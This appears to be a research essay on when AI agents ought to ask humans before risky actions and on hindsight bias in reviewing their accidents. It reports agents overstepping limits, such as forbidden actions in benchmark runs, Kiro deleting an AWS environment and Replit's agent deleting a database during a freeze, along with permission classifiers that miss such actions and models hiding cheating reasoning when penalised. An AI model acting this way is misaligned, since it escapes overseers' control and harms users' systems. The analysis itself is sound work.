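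Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software. The agent performed a forbidden action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. Raising the reasoning effort made almost no difference to the overall rate.

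The agent completed its task in 6,327 runs, and 1,209 of those included a forbidden action. Scoring only for success would count all 1,209 as good runs. Checking only for harm would also miss many of them, since 37% of all violations came from tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing went beyond their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, because agents may ask more often when a limit is obvious. But asking probably had some effect, since the simulated user refused any forbidden action an agent proposed.

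This method suits explicit limits, like the ones in the Replit and OpenClaw cases, better than judgements of risk. It also doesn't exclude hindsight entirely. The original cases came from news reports, online forums and similar sources, where people mostly describe actions that somebody objected to, and the damage may have influenced where they thought the limit lay. But once Zhang and colleagues had fixed the limits, the outcome of a run could no longer change them. Two reviewers examined 35 of the tasks and judged nearly all of them well designed.

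Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a more precise method in *Knowing When to Stop* for judgements that depend on what an agent has learned so far. They gave coding agents tasks with a planted fault, such as a folder that the agent had no permission to change. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent's own commands had shown that it couldn't continue without outside help. An agent that stopped before that step gave up too early, and one that carried on after it persisted too long. Some faults disappeared when the agent tried again, so an agent that always called for help would also do badly.

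Nearly every run that needed outside help reached the marked step, but 34.0% then continued until they had used all 80 permitted steps. Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions for using it, cut this share to 6.7% but also led to a few unnecessary handovers. Anthropic's research model likewise ended its exercise promptly when told in advance that it could do so without penalty.

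### Rare risks and unequal stakes

ASK-F1 works because every task is certain to have something missing. But when an agent defers because of a risk, most of its questions will usually turn out to have been unnecessary, even when it was right to ask them.

Suppose the clean-up script runs 1,040 times. In 40 runs the database names look suspicious and half of the runs would destroy a live database. In the other 1,000 the risk is 2%. This gives 20 live databases in each group. As before, a question costs $50, a lost database costs $10,000 and the engineer catches four out of five. If a question counts as relevant only when a database is live, the results are:

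| When the agent asks | Precision | Recall | ASK-F1 | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only in the 40 suspicious runs | 50% | 50% | 50% | $242,000 |
| In all 1,040 runs | 4% | 100% | 7% | $132,000 |

The agent should ask every time, because even a 2% risk is above its deferral threshold. Yet ASK-F1 gives a much higher score to the policy that costs $110,000 more. It scores each question by whether there was a problem to find, which the agent couldn't know when it asked. Using it to score questions about risks would bring back some of the outcome bias that HiL-Bench was meant to remove. Trinh and colleagues did not design it for this purpose, but a company that adapted it to approval requests could easily make this mistake.

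The measure also gives every blocker the same weight, so a wrong colour code counts as much as a wrong rule for deleting records. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues count adding an unrequested reaction to the user's own proposed code change as a violation, just like publishing the user's code. Many users would be more annoyed by a question about the reaction than by the reaction itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, with perfectly calibrated confidence, any threshold other than the one implied by the severity of each outcome leads to avoidable losses. A benchmark that ignores severity can't test whether an agent has the right threshold.

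Other training methods have only partly addressed this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a reward for the information a question brings, in addition to the reward for a correct final answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives more weight to questions about the kinds of information that matter most for completing software tasks. Neither method measures how much harm a question could prevent.

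Kalai and colleagues considered penalties that reflect the likely harm of each error, but thought them impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is fair for a public ranking, but a company testing its own agent can account for harm more easily by writing the same task twice with different stakes. If the clean-up script has a 0.5% risk of destroying a database, the agent should run it without asking when the loss would cost $1,000, and ask first when it would cost $100,000. An agent that does the same thing in both versions is ignoring the stakes, whether or not a database is lost.

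The burden of asking is easier to include. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, counted one unit of burden for each question an agent asked, plus up to one more if the question was hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking. A language model judged whether a question was worth asking based on the conversation up to that point, without seeing the reply or the task's outcome, so this part of the score was an ex ante judgement. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

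Limiting agents to between one and three questions per task cut the burden by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which tasks they failed as a result, since the harm from one wrongly deleted account could outweigh the benefit of asking many fewer questions. The limits also didn't apply to confirmations that a company's rules required, which are the closest equivalent to approval for a risky action. The users were simulated, so they never grew tired of answering or began to approve requests without reading them.

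## Approval rules at Amazon and in Claude Code

Engineers get tired, and every approval rule takes some of their attention. Amazon and Anthropic have recently changed such rules in opposite directions. Amazon required more human review after an interruption that press reports linked to a coding agent. Anthropic replaced most permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automatic check. Each rule implies a deferral threshold because it determines which risks warrant a human's time, though neither company states its rule as a probability of harm.

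### The interruption at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one region. Two months later, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter and that the outage mostly affected China.

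Amazon rejected this account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action.

Both accounts could be true, because Kiro could have decided to make a deletion that broad permissions allowed. But Amazon did not say whether Kiro had asked first. If it asked and the engineer approved, the agent did defer, and the engineer failed to stop the deletion. If the engineer had switched off the requests, a human had already decided that Kiro didn't need to ask. An anonymous senior employee quoted by The Decoder said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each step.

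After the outages, the same employee called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Deleting a live environment does look like an obvious risk, but a warning written before December would be better evidence that anyone had foreseen the outages.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second reviewer adds less than the first, who has already caught some of the errors. For the clean-up script, an engineer catches four dangerous runs out of five. A second engineer, equally good and fully independent, would catch four fifths of the rest, or 16% of all dangerous runs. If the second review also costs $50, it is worth paying for only when the risk is above 50/(0.16 × 10,000), or about 3.1%, which is five times the threshold for the first. Deleting a customer-facing system may well be that risky, but much routine work in production is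 not.

Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether its rule strikes the right balance, because Amazon gave no figures for how long peer reviews take, how many changes they delay or how many interruptions they prevent. Amazon said it added the safeguards to learn from the event, not because the event had a big impact. That reason is sound in principle, since the same permissions might have let an agent delete something more important than a spending tool, but it leaves out c, the burden of asking.

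### The retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly wrote that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Fortune, 2026).

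Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. Press reports also describe a wider measure. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell's plan for "controlled friction" in changes to about 335 critical retail systems, and The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes this as a temporary reset. A rule for all changes to critical systems, whoever or whatever wrote them, would be consistent with Amazon's denial. The main points in dispute are:

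| Question | Press reports | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What caused the AWS interruption? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | An engineer's role had overly broad permissions |
| How many such AWS outages were there? | At least two | One |
| What part did AI play in the retail outages? | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a series of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
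| Did AI-assisted changes need new approval? | Yes, from senior engineers | No |

According to Amazon, the one retail incident that involved AI happened after an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a rule requiring the agent to ask would not have helped, because the engineer already had the final decision and made a bad one. Updating the wiki would have helped more, and Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance.

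One advantage of a 90-day limit over an open-ended rule is that somebody must decide whether to renew it. A rule can also cover fewer actions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a team at Amazon that uses an agent to diagnose faults at night. Because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, the team can require approval for the remaining 3.1% and leave the agent free to investigate. A single call in that 3.1% could still do a lot of damage.

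### Permission requests in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic says such a high rate suggests that many users click through without reading.

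The approval rate alone cannot show this, because if one command in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. That figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, since people also reject plans when they want something else. Many users also avoid approval requests altogether by starting in a mode that skips permission checks, which happens in a quarter of interactive sessions.

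To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

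The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the best available evidence for OpenAI's warning that repeated confirmations make people approve everything. But fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

It is hard to say how closely 13.6% matches the catch rate of engineers at work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. An engineer who gets one question a week about a live database would presumably have a much higher catch rate than either figure.

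Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and might have used manual approval for riskier work. It also depends on which sessions were flagged. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions when the automatic check is on, the share with serious harm will be lower even if the check prevents nothing.

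### The automatic check

In auto mode, a language-model classifier checks many of the agent's proposed actions before they run and allows or blocks each one. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Most decisions therefore never reach a human, which is the main difference between auto mode and deferral.

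Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's earlier tests used real actions. The classifier needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

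The classifier decides before the action runs, so the outcome cannot influence its decision. Hindsight could still have affected the test of its accuracy. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Some may have been flagged only because they did damage, while equally reckless actions that did none went unnoticed.

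Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, avoided this by fixing in advance what the agent was allowed to change. They gave Claude Code 128 routine requests, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs, and often left it vague which jobs the user meant. Jobs belonging to other people had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and the researchers compared each one with the list of permitted targets. The results were much worse than Anthropic's:

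| Test | Actions missed that it should have stopped | Acceptable actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier examined | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not directly comparable with the 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Their test also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the check and made it the default. But vague requests are common in ordinary work, and asking the user would be most useful for those requests. In the same tests, auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only slightly, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%.

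These rates determine when an automatic check is worth running. The check has a small cost of its own, a, and a needless block costs b. If it needlessly blocks a share f of harmless actions and stops a share q of harmful ones, it is worth running when the probability of harm is above approximately

(a + f·b)/(q·L).

Suppose a check costs two cents, a needless block costs $50 and the potential loss is $10,000, as for the clean-up script. With Anthropic's rates for real actions, the check is worth running if the risk is above about 1 in 38,000. With the rates that Ji and colleagues found for all actions, the risk must be above about 1 in 190, which is close to the 1 in 160 at which it is worth asking a good engineer. The $50 is probably too high for most blocks, because Claude often finds another way without help. Still, the check can become expensive on ambiguous commands, even if it costs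 almost nothing on ordinary ones.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions because it sells Claude's work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site for customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. These users chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality.

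The programmer and writer Simon Willison, who is independent of Anthropic, accepts that approving every action makes people careless. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. One engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed already checks every step by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure, because a mistake there could be catastrophic (L in the threshold is higher). He uses auto mode for the rest.

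### Whether the human would have said no

In Anthropic's study, 86% of the testers approved a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Yet a reviewer who concludes that an agent should have asked usually assumes that the human would have said no.

Whether asking was worthwhile depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches dangerous actions. If the engineer in the clean-up example catches only 14% of dangerous scripts instead of 80%, the deferral threshold rises from 0.625% to 50/(0.14 × 10,000), or about 3.6%. Suppose the agent ran the script without asking, at a risk of 2%. With an 80% catch rate, the agent should have deferred, because a $50 question would have prevented $160 of expected damage. With a 14% catch rate, the question would have prevented only $28, so going ahead was the better choice.

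Knowing the outcome can also distort the reviewer's judgement here. A reviewer who knows that a live database was on the list will find it hard to imagine an engineer approving the script. But the engineer would have seen a list of plausible names, perhaps in the fiftieth request of the day.

An overestimate of the catch rate multiplies any overestimate of the risk. Suppose the true risk was 0.5% and the true catch rate 14%, so that asking would have prevented $7 of expected damage. A reviewer who remembers the risk as 0.7% and assumes a catch rate of 80% will put the figure at $56, which is eight times too high and just enough to make a question that costs $50 look worthwhile.

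Even people with time to read and think carefully may disagree about what to allow. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged whether 106 proposed changes in simulated office tasks were authorized, answering yes, no or unsure. A clear majority answered yes or no on only 78 of the changes, and nearly a quarter of all individual answers were "unsure". A reviewer should therefore hesitate to assume that a particular engineer would have refused.

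The 14% catch rate doesn't fit well with a $50 question, however, because the testers answered a stream of routine requests that probably took a few seconds each. If a quick glance costs 30 cents, the threshold is only 0.3/(0.14 × 10,000), or about 0.02%, even with such a poor catch rate. A $50 interruption should buy more attention than a glance, and the worst case is a company that pays the $50 and doesn't get it.

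What a human would have done if asked also matters less when they have set an explicit limit. Replit's agent should not have deleted a database during a freeze, even if Lemkin would have approved the command without reading it, because the freeze gave him the right to decide.

A good reply to all this is that a weak approver is a reason to improve approval, not to excuse agents for not asking. The costs of the clean-up script support this. Over 1,000 runs at a 2% risk, never asking costs $200,000 on average, and always asking the engineer who catches 14% costs $222,000. Dropping the questions would therefore save $22,000. Raising that engineer's catch rate to 80% would bring the cost down to $90,000, a saving of $132,000. A company that responds to a low catch rate only by asking less gives up most of the possible saving.

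One way to improve approval is to show the approver what a command would do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs the command in an isolated copy of the environment and then writes a short report of its effects. In one example, the user had asked for a database update, and the report showed that the command would also delete three tables. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record of effects. The approver in these tests was a language model, and the reports raised its cost only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. Humans might benefit even more from the shorter text, but the cost and speed figures don't show whether they would.

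A reviewer can therefore find, for the same accident, that the agent was right not to ask, given who would have answered, and that the company was wrong to leave its approval process in that state.

### How biased reviews move the threshold

An agent's sense of risk comes partly from earlier reviews, through its instructions, training or notes. If those reviews make it believe that every risk is k times as high as it really is, it will ask when k·p is above p*, which means when the true probability of harm, p, is above p*/k.

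With k = 5, the agent in the clean-up example asks at any true risk above 0.125% instead of 0.625%. If an action's true risk is 0.3%, the agent estimates it at 1.5% and asks. The question costs $50 and prevents $24 of expected damage, for a net loss of $26. The deferral is needless, but it seems worthwhile to the agent and to anyone who shares its beliefs.

Reviews of successful runs can instead lower the believed risk. If it falls to a fifth of the true risk, the agent asks only when the true risk is above 3.125%. An action with a true risk of 2% then seems to have a risk of 0.4%, so the agent goes ahead without asking. Asking would have prevented $160 of expected damage for $50, so this missed deferral loses $110 on average. About four needless deferrals of the kind in the last paragraph would lose as much.

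In general, a needless question loses at most the $50 it costs, while the expected loss from failing to ask grows with the risk. But low-risk actions are usually far more common, so the small losses from needless questions may still add up to more. A company would have to count both kinds of action to tell which bias hurts it more.

Whether reviews lead a company to require more approvals or fewer depends largely on which files people read. Suppose five of an agent's 1,000 runs destroy a database, a risk of 0.5%. A company that reviews all five accidents and one in 20 of the other runs will read about 55 files, and about 9% of those will contain an accident. A reviewer who takes 9% as the risk will overestimate it 18-fold. Counting each uneventful file 20 times brings the estimate back to 0.5%, but the reviewer has to know how the company picked the files.

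Small random samples, by contrast, tend to make the risk look too low. If the true risk is 2% per run, a sample of 20 runs will contain no accidents about two times out of three, and most companies will draw only one sample.

A log of past approval requests biases judgment in the same direction as a clean sample does, because most of the requests will have been about harmless actions, even if every request was worth making.

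The two companies' histories fit this pattern but hardly prove it. Amazon added peer review after studying an interruption. Anthropic removed most of its approval requests, partly because its records showed that users nearly always approved them. It also measured how often people caught a dangerous command, which gave it a much better reason for the change than the approval records alone.

Adding approval requests after an accident can also increase the remaining risk, because each request may make the human less likely to catch harmful actions in the others. Suppose an agent has ten actions with a 5% risk each and a hundred with a 0.3% risk each, and the potential loss from each action is $10,000. If the agent asks only about the ten and the human catches 17% of the harmful ones, the human prevents $850 of expected damage. If it asks about all 110 and the catch rate falls to 5% for all of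 them, the human prevents only $400.

This example assumes that fatigue affects every request, whereas in Anthropic's study the early requests in a session still had the higher catch rate. But it shows how a company could get stuck in a cycle. The company adds approval requests after an accident, people read them less closely, and someone approves the next harmful action. If the review of that accident leads the company to add more requests, the catch rate will fall again. No published study has followed a company through this cycle.

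An agent that learns from approvals can instead come to ask for them less often. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in. When a simulated user had approved 95% of its requests, the agent inferred that the user wanted fewer of them and stopped pausing for approval of low-risk plans. It still paused for some things, such as security-sensitive files. This is sensible if the user read the requests, but if the user was approving them without reading because of fatigue, the agent has wrongly taken the approvals as a sign of trust.

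How strongly an approval indicates that an action is safe depends on the share of harmful actions the human would stop. Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of being harmful and the human approves 97% of harmless actions. If the human would stop 80% of harmful actions, an approval lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the human would stop only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, an approval lowers it to about 0.45%, so asking gives the agent little new information.

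## Blind readings in malpractice cases and a review procedure for AI agents

An accident cannot influence a reviewer who doesn't know about it. Courts can seldom hide a bad outcome from jurors, because nobody sues over a decision that turned out well. Blind review is easier in radiology, where the scan that a doctor may have misread still exists and other doctors can read it without hearing what happened to the patient. Similarly, a reviewer can read an AI agent's stored transcript up to the agent's decision and stop there.

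### A disputed scan among six

Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, tested blind reading with a lawsuit over a CT scan taken after a major injury. Four expert witnesses for the plaintiff had found a fracture of the T3 vertebra in the upper back, a fracture of T10 further down, and a one-millimetre widening of the joints at T10, none of which the original radiologist had reported. The researchers put the scan among five others, to resemble an ordinary emergency caseload, and sent all six to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit or the outcome.

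None of the 31 readers reported the T3 fracture or the widened joints, and 19 reported the T10 fracture. According to *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases* in the Spokane Journal of Business, the injury at the centre of the settled lawsuit was one of the two that everyone missed. The readers, who received $100 each, don't seem to have been careless, since all 31 read the control scan correctly and 30 correctly read the other major-injury scan.

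If even one in ten radiologists would normally report an injury, the chance that 31 in a row would miss it is about 4%. So an ordinary radiologist would probably have missed the central injury too. The T10 fracture is harder to judge, because 61% of the readers saw what the original radiologist overlooked. Blind readings can measure that percentage, but somebody still has to decide whether it is high enough to make missing the fracture negligent.

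The expert witnesses were also working for one side, which may be another reason they saw more. AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony* describes research at Johns Hopkins in which experts commonly used by plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities on chest X-rays far more often than independent radiologists did. Semelka and colleagues had no group of neutral radiologists who knew the outcome, so their study can't separate the effect of hindsight from that of partisanship. It also concerns only one disputed scan.

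The study's design may be more useful than its result to a company that reviews agents. The 31 readers wrote their own reports instead of grading the first radiologist's, and the researchers compared the two. A reviewer does what these readers did by reading a transcript up to the decision and writing down what the agent should do next.

### Seeing the answer first

An abnormality can look obvious once somebody has pointed it out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about malpractice suits in the 1990s, on how hard it is to convince jurors afterward that a trained radiologist could excusably have missed it. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) measured this effect in an experiment.

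In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012), 97 people looked at blurred photographs and estimated the probability that each contained a person. Another 60 people, the evaluators, estimated what share of the first group had said yes. Twenty evaluators saw the clear photograph beforehand, twenty read whether it contained a person, and twenty had no hint. For photographs that the first group found equally hard, evaluators who had seen the clear version gave estimates 35 percentage points higher when there was a person than when there wasn't. The gap was 18 points for those who had only read the answer and 8 for those without a hint.

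Seeing the answer had about twice the effect of reading it. Screenshots of a wrecked database might likewise affect a reviewer more than a one-line description would, although nobody has tested that.

The researchers also tracked where the two groups looked. Among the photographs with people in them, bias was greatest for those the groups had looked at most differently. In a last experiment, 34 evaluators judged half of the photographs as before and half with moving dots showing where the original viewers had looked. With the dots, the average bias for photographs with people fell from 6.7 percentage points to 3.2.

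Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* somewhat overstates the evidence that this technique works. The bias also fell from 7.9 points to 6.3 in a control group without dots, and the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance. The dots did make the evaluators' estimates more accurate than the control group's. For photographs without people, the dots had no significant effect.

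A transcript contains something similar to the dots, because it shows which files an agent opened, in what order, and often what it wrote about them. Reading it from the beginning takes a reviewer through the forty harmless lines the agent saw before the important one. A reviewer who starts at the deletion and searches backwards for a warning will usually find one.

### Warnings, reasons and split trials

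Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is easier than hiding it from them, but it may not reduce their hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes an early test in which Fischhoff told participants that people exaggerate how much they would have known and asked them to do everything they could to avoid this. Their bias did not fall significantly.

The judge's warning in the flood-bridge study did no better. Before the evidence, the judge told half of the jurors to consider how events "could have turned out differently". Afterwards, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might not have happened. Of the 25 jurors who were warned, 14 (56.0%) held the city liable, compared with 15 of the other 26 (57.7%). With groups this small, the true reduction could be more than 25 percentage points, so the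 result is weaker evidence against warnings than it looks.

Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the jurors never did the exercise, because nobody made them write anything down. Other attempts have worked better. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports promising results from instructing jurors in advance, and Peters describes an experiment by Stallard and Worthington in which a warning from the defence lawyer reduced the bias. A company has little reason to rely on a warning, though, even if one is easy to give.

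Writing down reasons has better support. In 1988 Arkes and colleagues asked neuropsychologists to give one reason why each possible diagnosis in a case might be correct, and fewer of them then showed hindsight bias. Across five studies of this remedy tallied by Wu and colleagues, the bias fell significantly on ten of 18 questions and rose significantly on two. It may rise when people struggle to think of alternatives, because the difficulty makes the actual outcome seem inevitable. Asking for one or two reasons is therefore safer than asking for ten.

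Courts can also split a trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was at fault before they hear how bad the injuries were. In a 1963 study that Peters cites, defendants won 34% of ordinary trials and 56% of split ones. In a later simulation, plaintiffs won 87.5% of ordinary trials and 62.5% of split ones, though winning plaintiffs received more money in the split trials.

Neither comparison shows what the jurors would have decided without knowing that anything had gone wrong. Matt Groebe, then a doctoral student in psychology, tested this with an adapted version of the Duluth case, in the first of two experiments he describes in The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants. Of the participants who read the case as a planning decision, 41% wanted to require a bridge operator. In a split trial, where jurors knew there had been a flood but not how severe it was, 54% held the city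 liable. In an ordinary trial, 95% did.

Splitting the trial still left a gap of 13 percentage points, between 41% and 54%. Groebe concludes that the split essentially eliminated hindsight bias because this gap was not statistically significant, but that is too strong, since the gap may well reflect a real difference. Hiding the severity did have a large effect on the verdict, even though the estimated probability of a flood did not differ significantly among the three groups. Since severity changed the verdict without clearly changing the estimated risk, a reviewer should record a verdict as well as a probability before learning the outcome.

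### What courts ask about earlier decisions

Legal rules mostly tell courts to judge a decision by what could be known when it was made, but they give less guidance on how to do so. Judge Learned Hand stated his negligence formula in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. The formula weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm. It amounts to the deferral threshold without the catch rate, because Hand did not ask how often an attendant would have prevented the accident.

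The US Supreme Court was more explicit in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried into a shop for orange juice, seen a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Officers injured him before they learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The Court held that jurors must judge the use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The rule also means that an officer who had no good reason to use force is not excused if the suspect turns out to be armed.

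The Court also made allowance for split-second judgements. This allowance usually applies less to an AI agent than to a police officer, because the agent can wait for an answer at little risk except in urgent cases, such as when a disk is about to fill up.

Courts give company directors more protection. Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally don't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. They look mainly at how the directors decided. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with no written analysis, even though the buyer was paying well above the market price.

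Peters notes that Arkes and Schipani considered a similar standard for doctors but recommended split trials instead. The part about information applies to agents better than the part about good faith, because a reviewer can see whether an agent ran an obvious check. It is much harder to establish whether the agent sincerely believed that its target was simulated, and Anthropic's first assessment of the Claude incidents went wrong by relying on that belief.

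Peters also discusses Rachlinski's proposal to take the standard from established custom, so that jurors don't have to set it after the accident. The equivalent for agents is a written approval rule. But custom can be wrong. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few competitors did. If most engineers would let a script run, that is good evidence that an agent behaved normally in doing so, but weaker evidence that it was right.

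Peters argues against reforms that help only defendants. Jurors also have biases in defendants' favour, such as distrust of plaintiffs' motives, and many injured people never sue. Correcting one distortion but not the opposite one can make verdicts less accurate overall. Reviews of agents carry the same risk. If a company judged only its accidents blind, it would remove a pressure on agents to ask more often, while users who find questions annoying would keep pressing them to ask less.

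### Paying for harm without judging the decision

Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it whether or not the decision was reasonable, so jurors don't have to reconstruct what the risk looked like beforehand. Peters lists strict liability among the proposed answers to hindsight bias and credits the proposal to Korobkin and Ulen.

The case for strict liability is clearest from the victim's side. Suppose the databases in the clean-up example belong to the company's customers. At a risk of 0.5%, the company is right to let the agent run the script without asking, and over 1,000 runs its customers lose five databases worth $50,000. If a court correctly judges each decision by what the agent knew, the customers get nothing, while the company saves the $50,000 it would have spent on questions. Under strict liability, the company, which profits from taking the risk, has to compensate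 the customers.

Making the company pay for all the harm, as well as for the questions, can also give it the right incentive, which is to have the agent ask exactly when the risk is above the deferral threshold. But the company still has to estimate that risk, p. If it bases its estimate on reviews of accidents, hindsight bias will affect the estimate instead of the court's judgment.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies this approach to products, including software such as AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that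 the product was defective, so manufacturers have a reason to keep transcripts.

Most of the accidents in this field would fall outside the directive, because only natural persons can claim and damage to data counts only if the owner did not use the data for professional purposes. A company whose agent deletes its customer records cannot claim, though someone whose agent deletes the family photographs might be able to.

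The directive does not remove hindsight entirely either. A court must decide whether the software was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and judges may expect more after seeing the damage. The directive partly guards against this. A product is not defective merely because a better one came later, and manufacturers can generally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

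### Explaining an action or finding fault with it

Some safety researchers would object to asking whether the agent should have deferred. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, argues that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention is, so an investigator should work out why the action made sense. A list of things somebody could have done differently does not explain what happened, because it describes events that did not occur.

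The framework Ezell and colleagues propose for agents comes from the same tradition. They point to a classification used in aviation, which sorts an accident's causes into the unsafe act, the conditions behind it, the supervision and the organisation. For the clean-up script, reviewers using this approach would ask why a live database was named like a test database and why the agent had permission to delete it. Answering those questions may prevent more accidents than any verdict on the agent.

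Dekker also warns that blame leads people to hide their mistakes. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising a language model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide such behaviour. A company that trains a model on harsh verdicts might get less informative transcripts as well as more questions from the model.

Critics reply that nearly every action made sense to whoever took it, so explaining why someone acted doesn't show whether the risk was reasonable or reckless. In 2009 the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals also need to hold people accountable, for example when a doctor keeps failing to wash their hands even though the hospital has made it easy. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether a comparable person in the same position would have done the same. Semelka's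 31 readers amount to a quantitative version of that test.

For agents, the critics seem right that a verdict is necessary, because a company has to decide whether the next agent should ask. Mythos 5's actions made sense given its belief that the internet was simulated, but that explanation didn't settle whether it should have stopped. Still, a verdict on an agent need not involve the kind of blame that worries Dekker. It can be a finding that the agent's threshold for asking was too high, just as an engineer might find a valve set to the wrong pressure.

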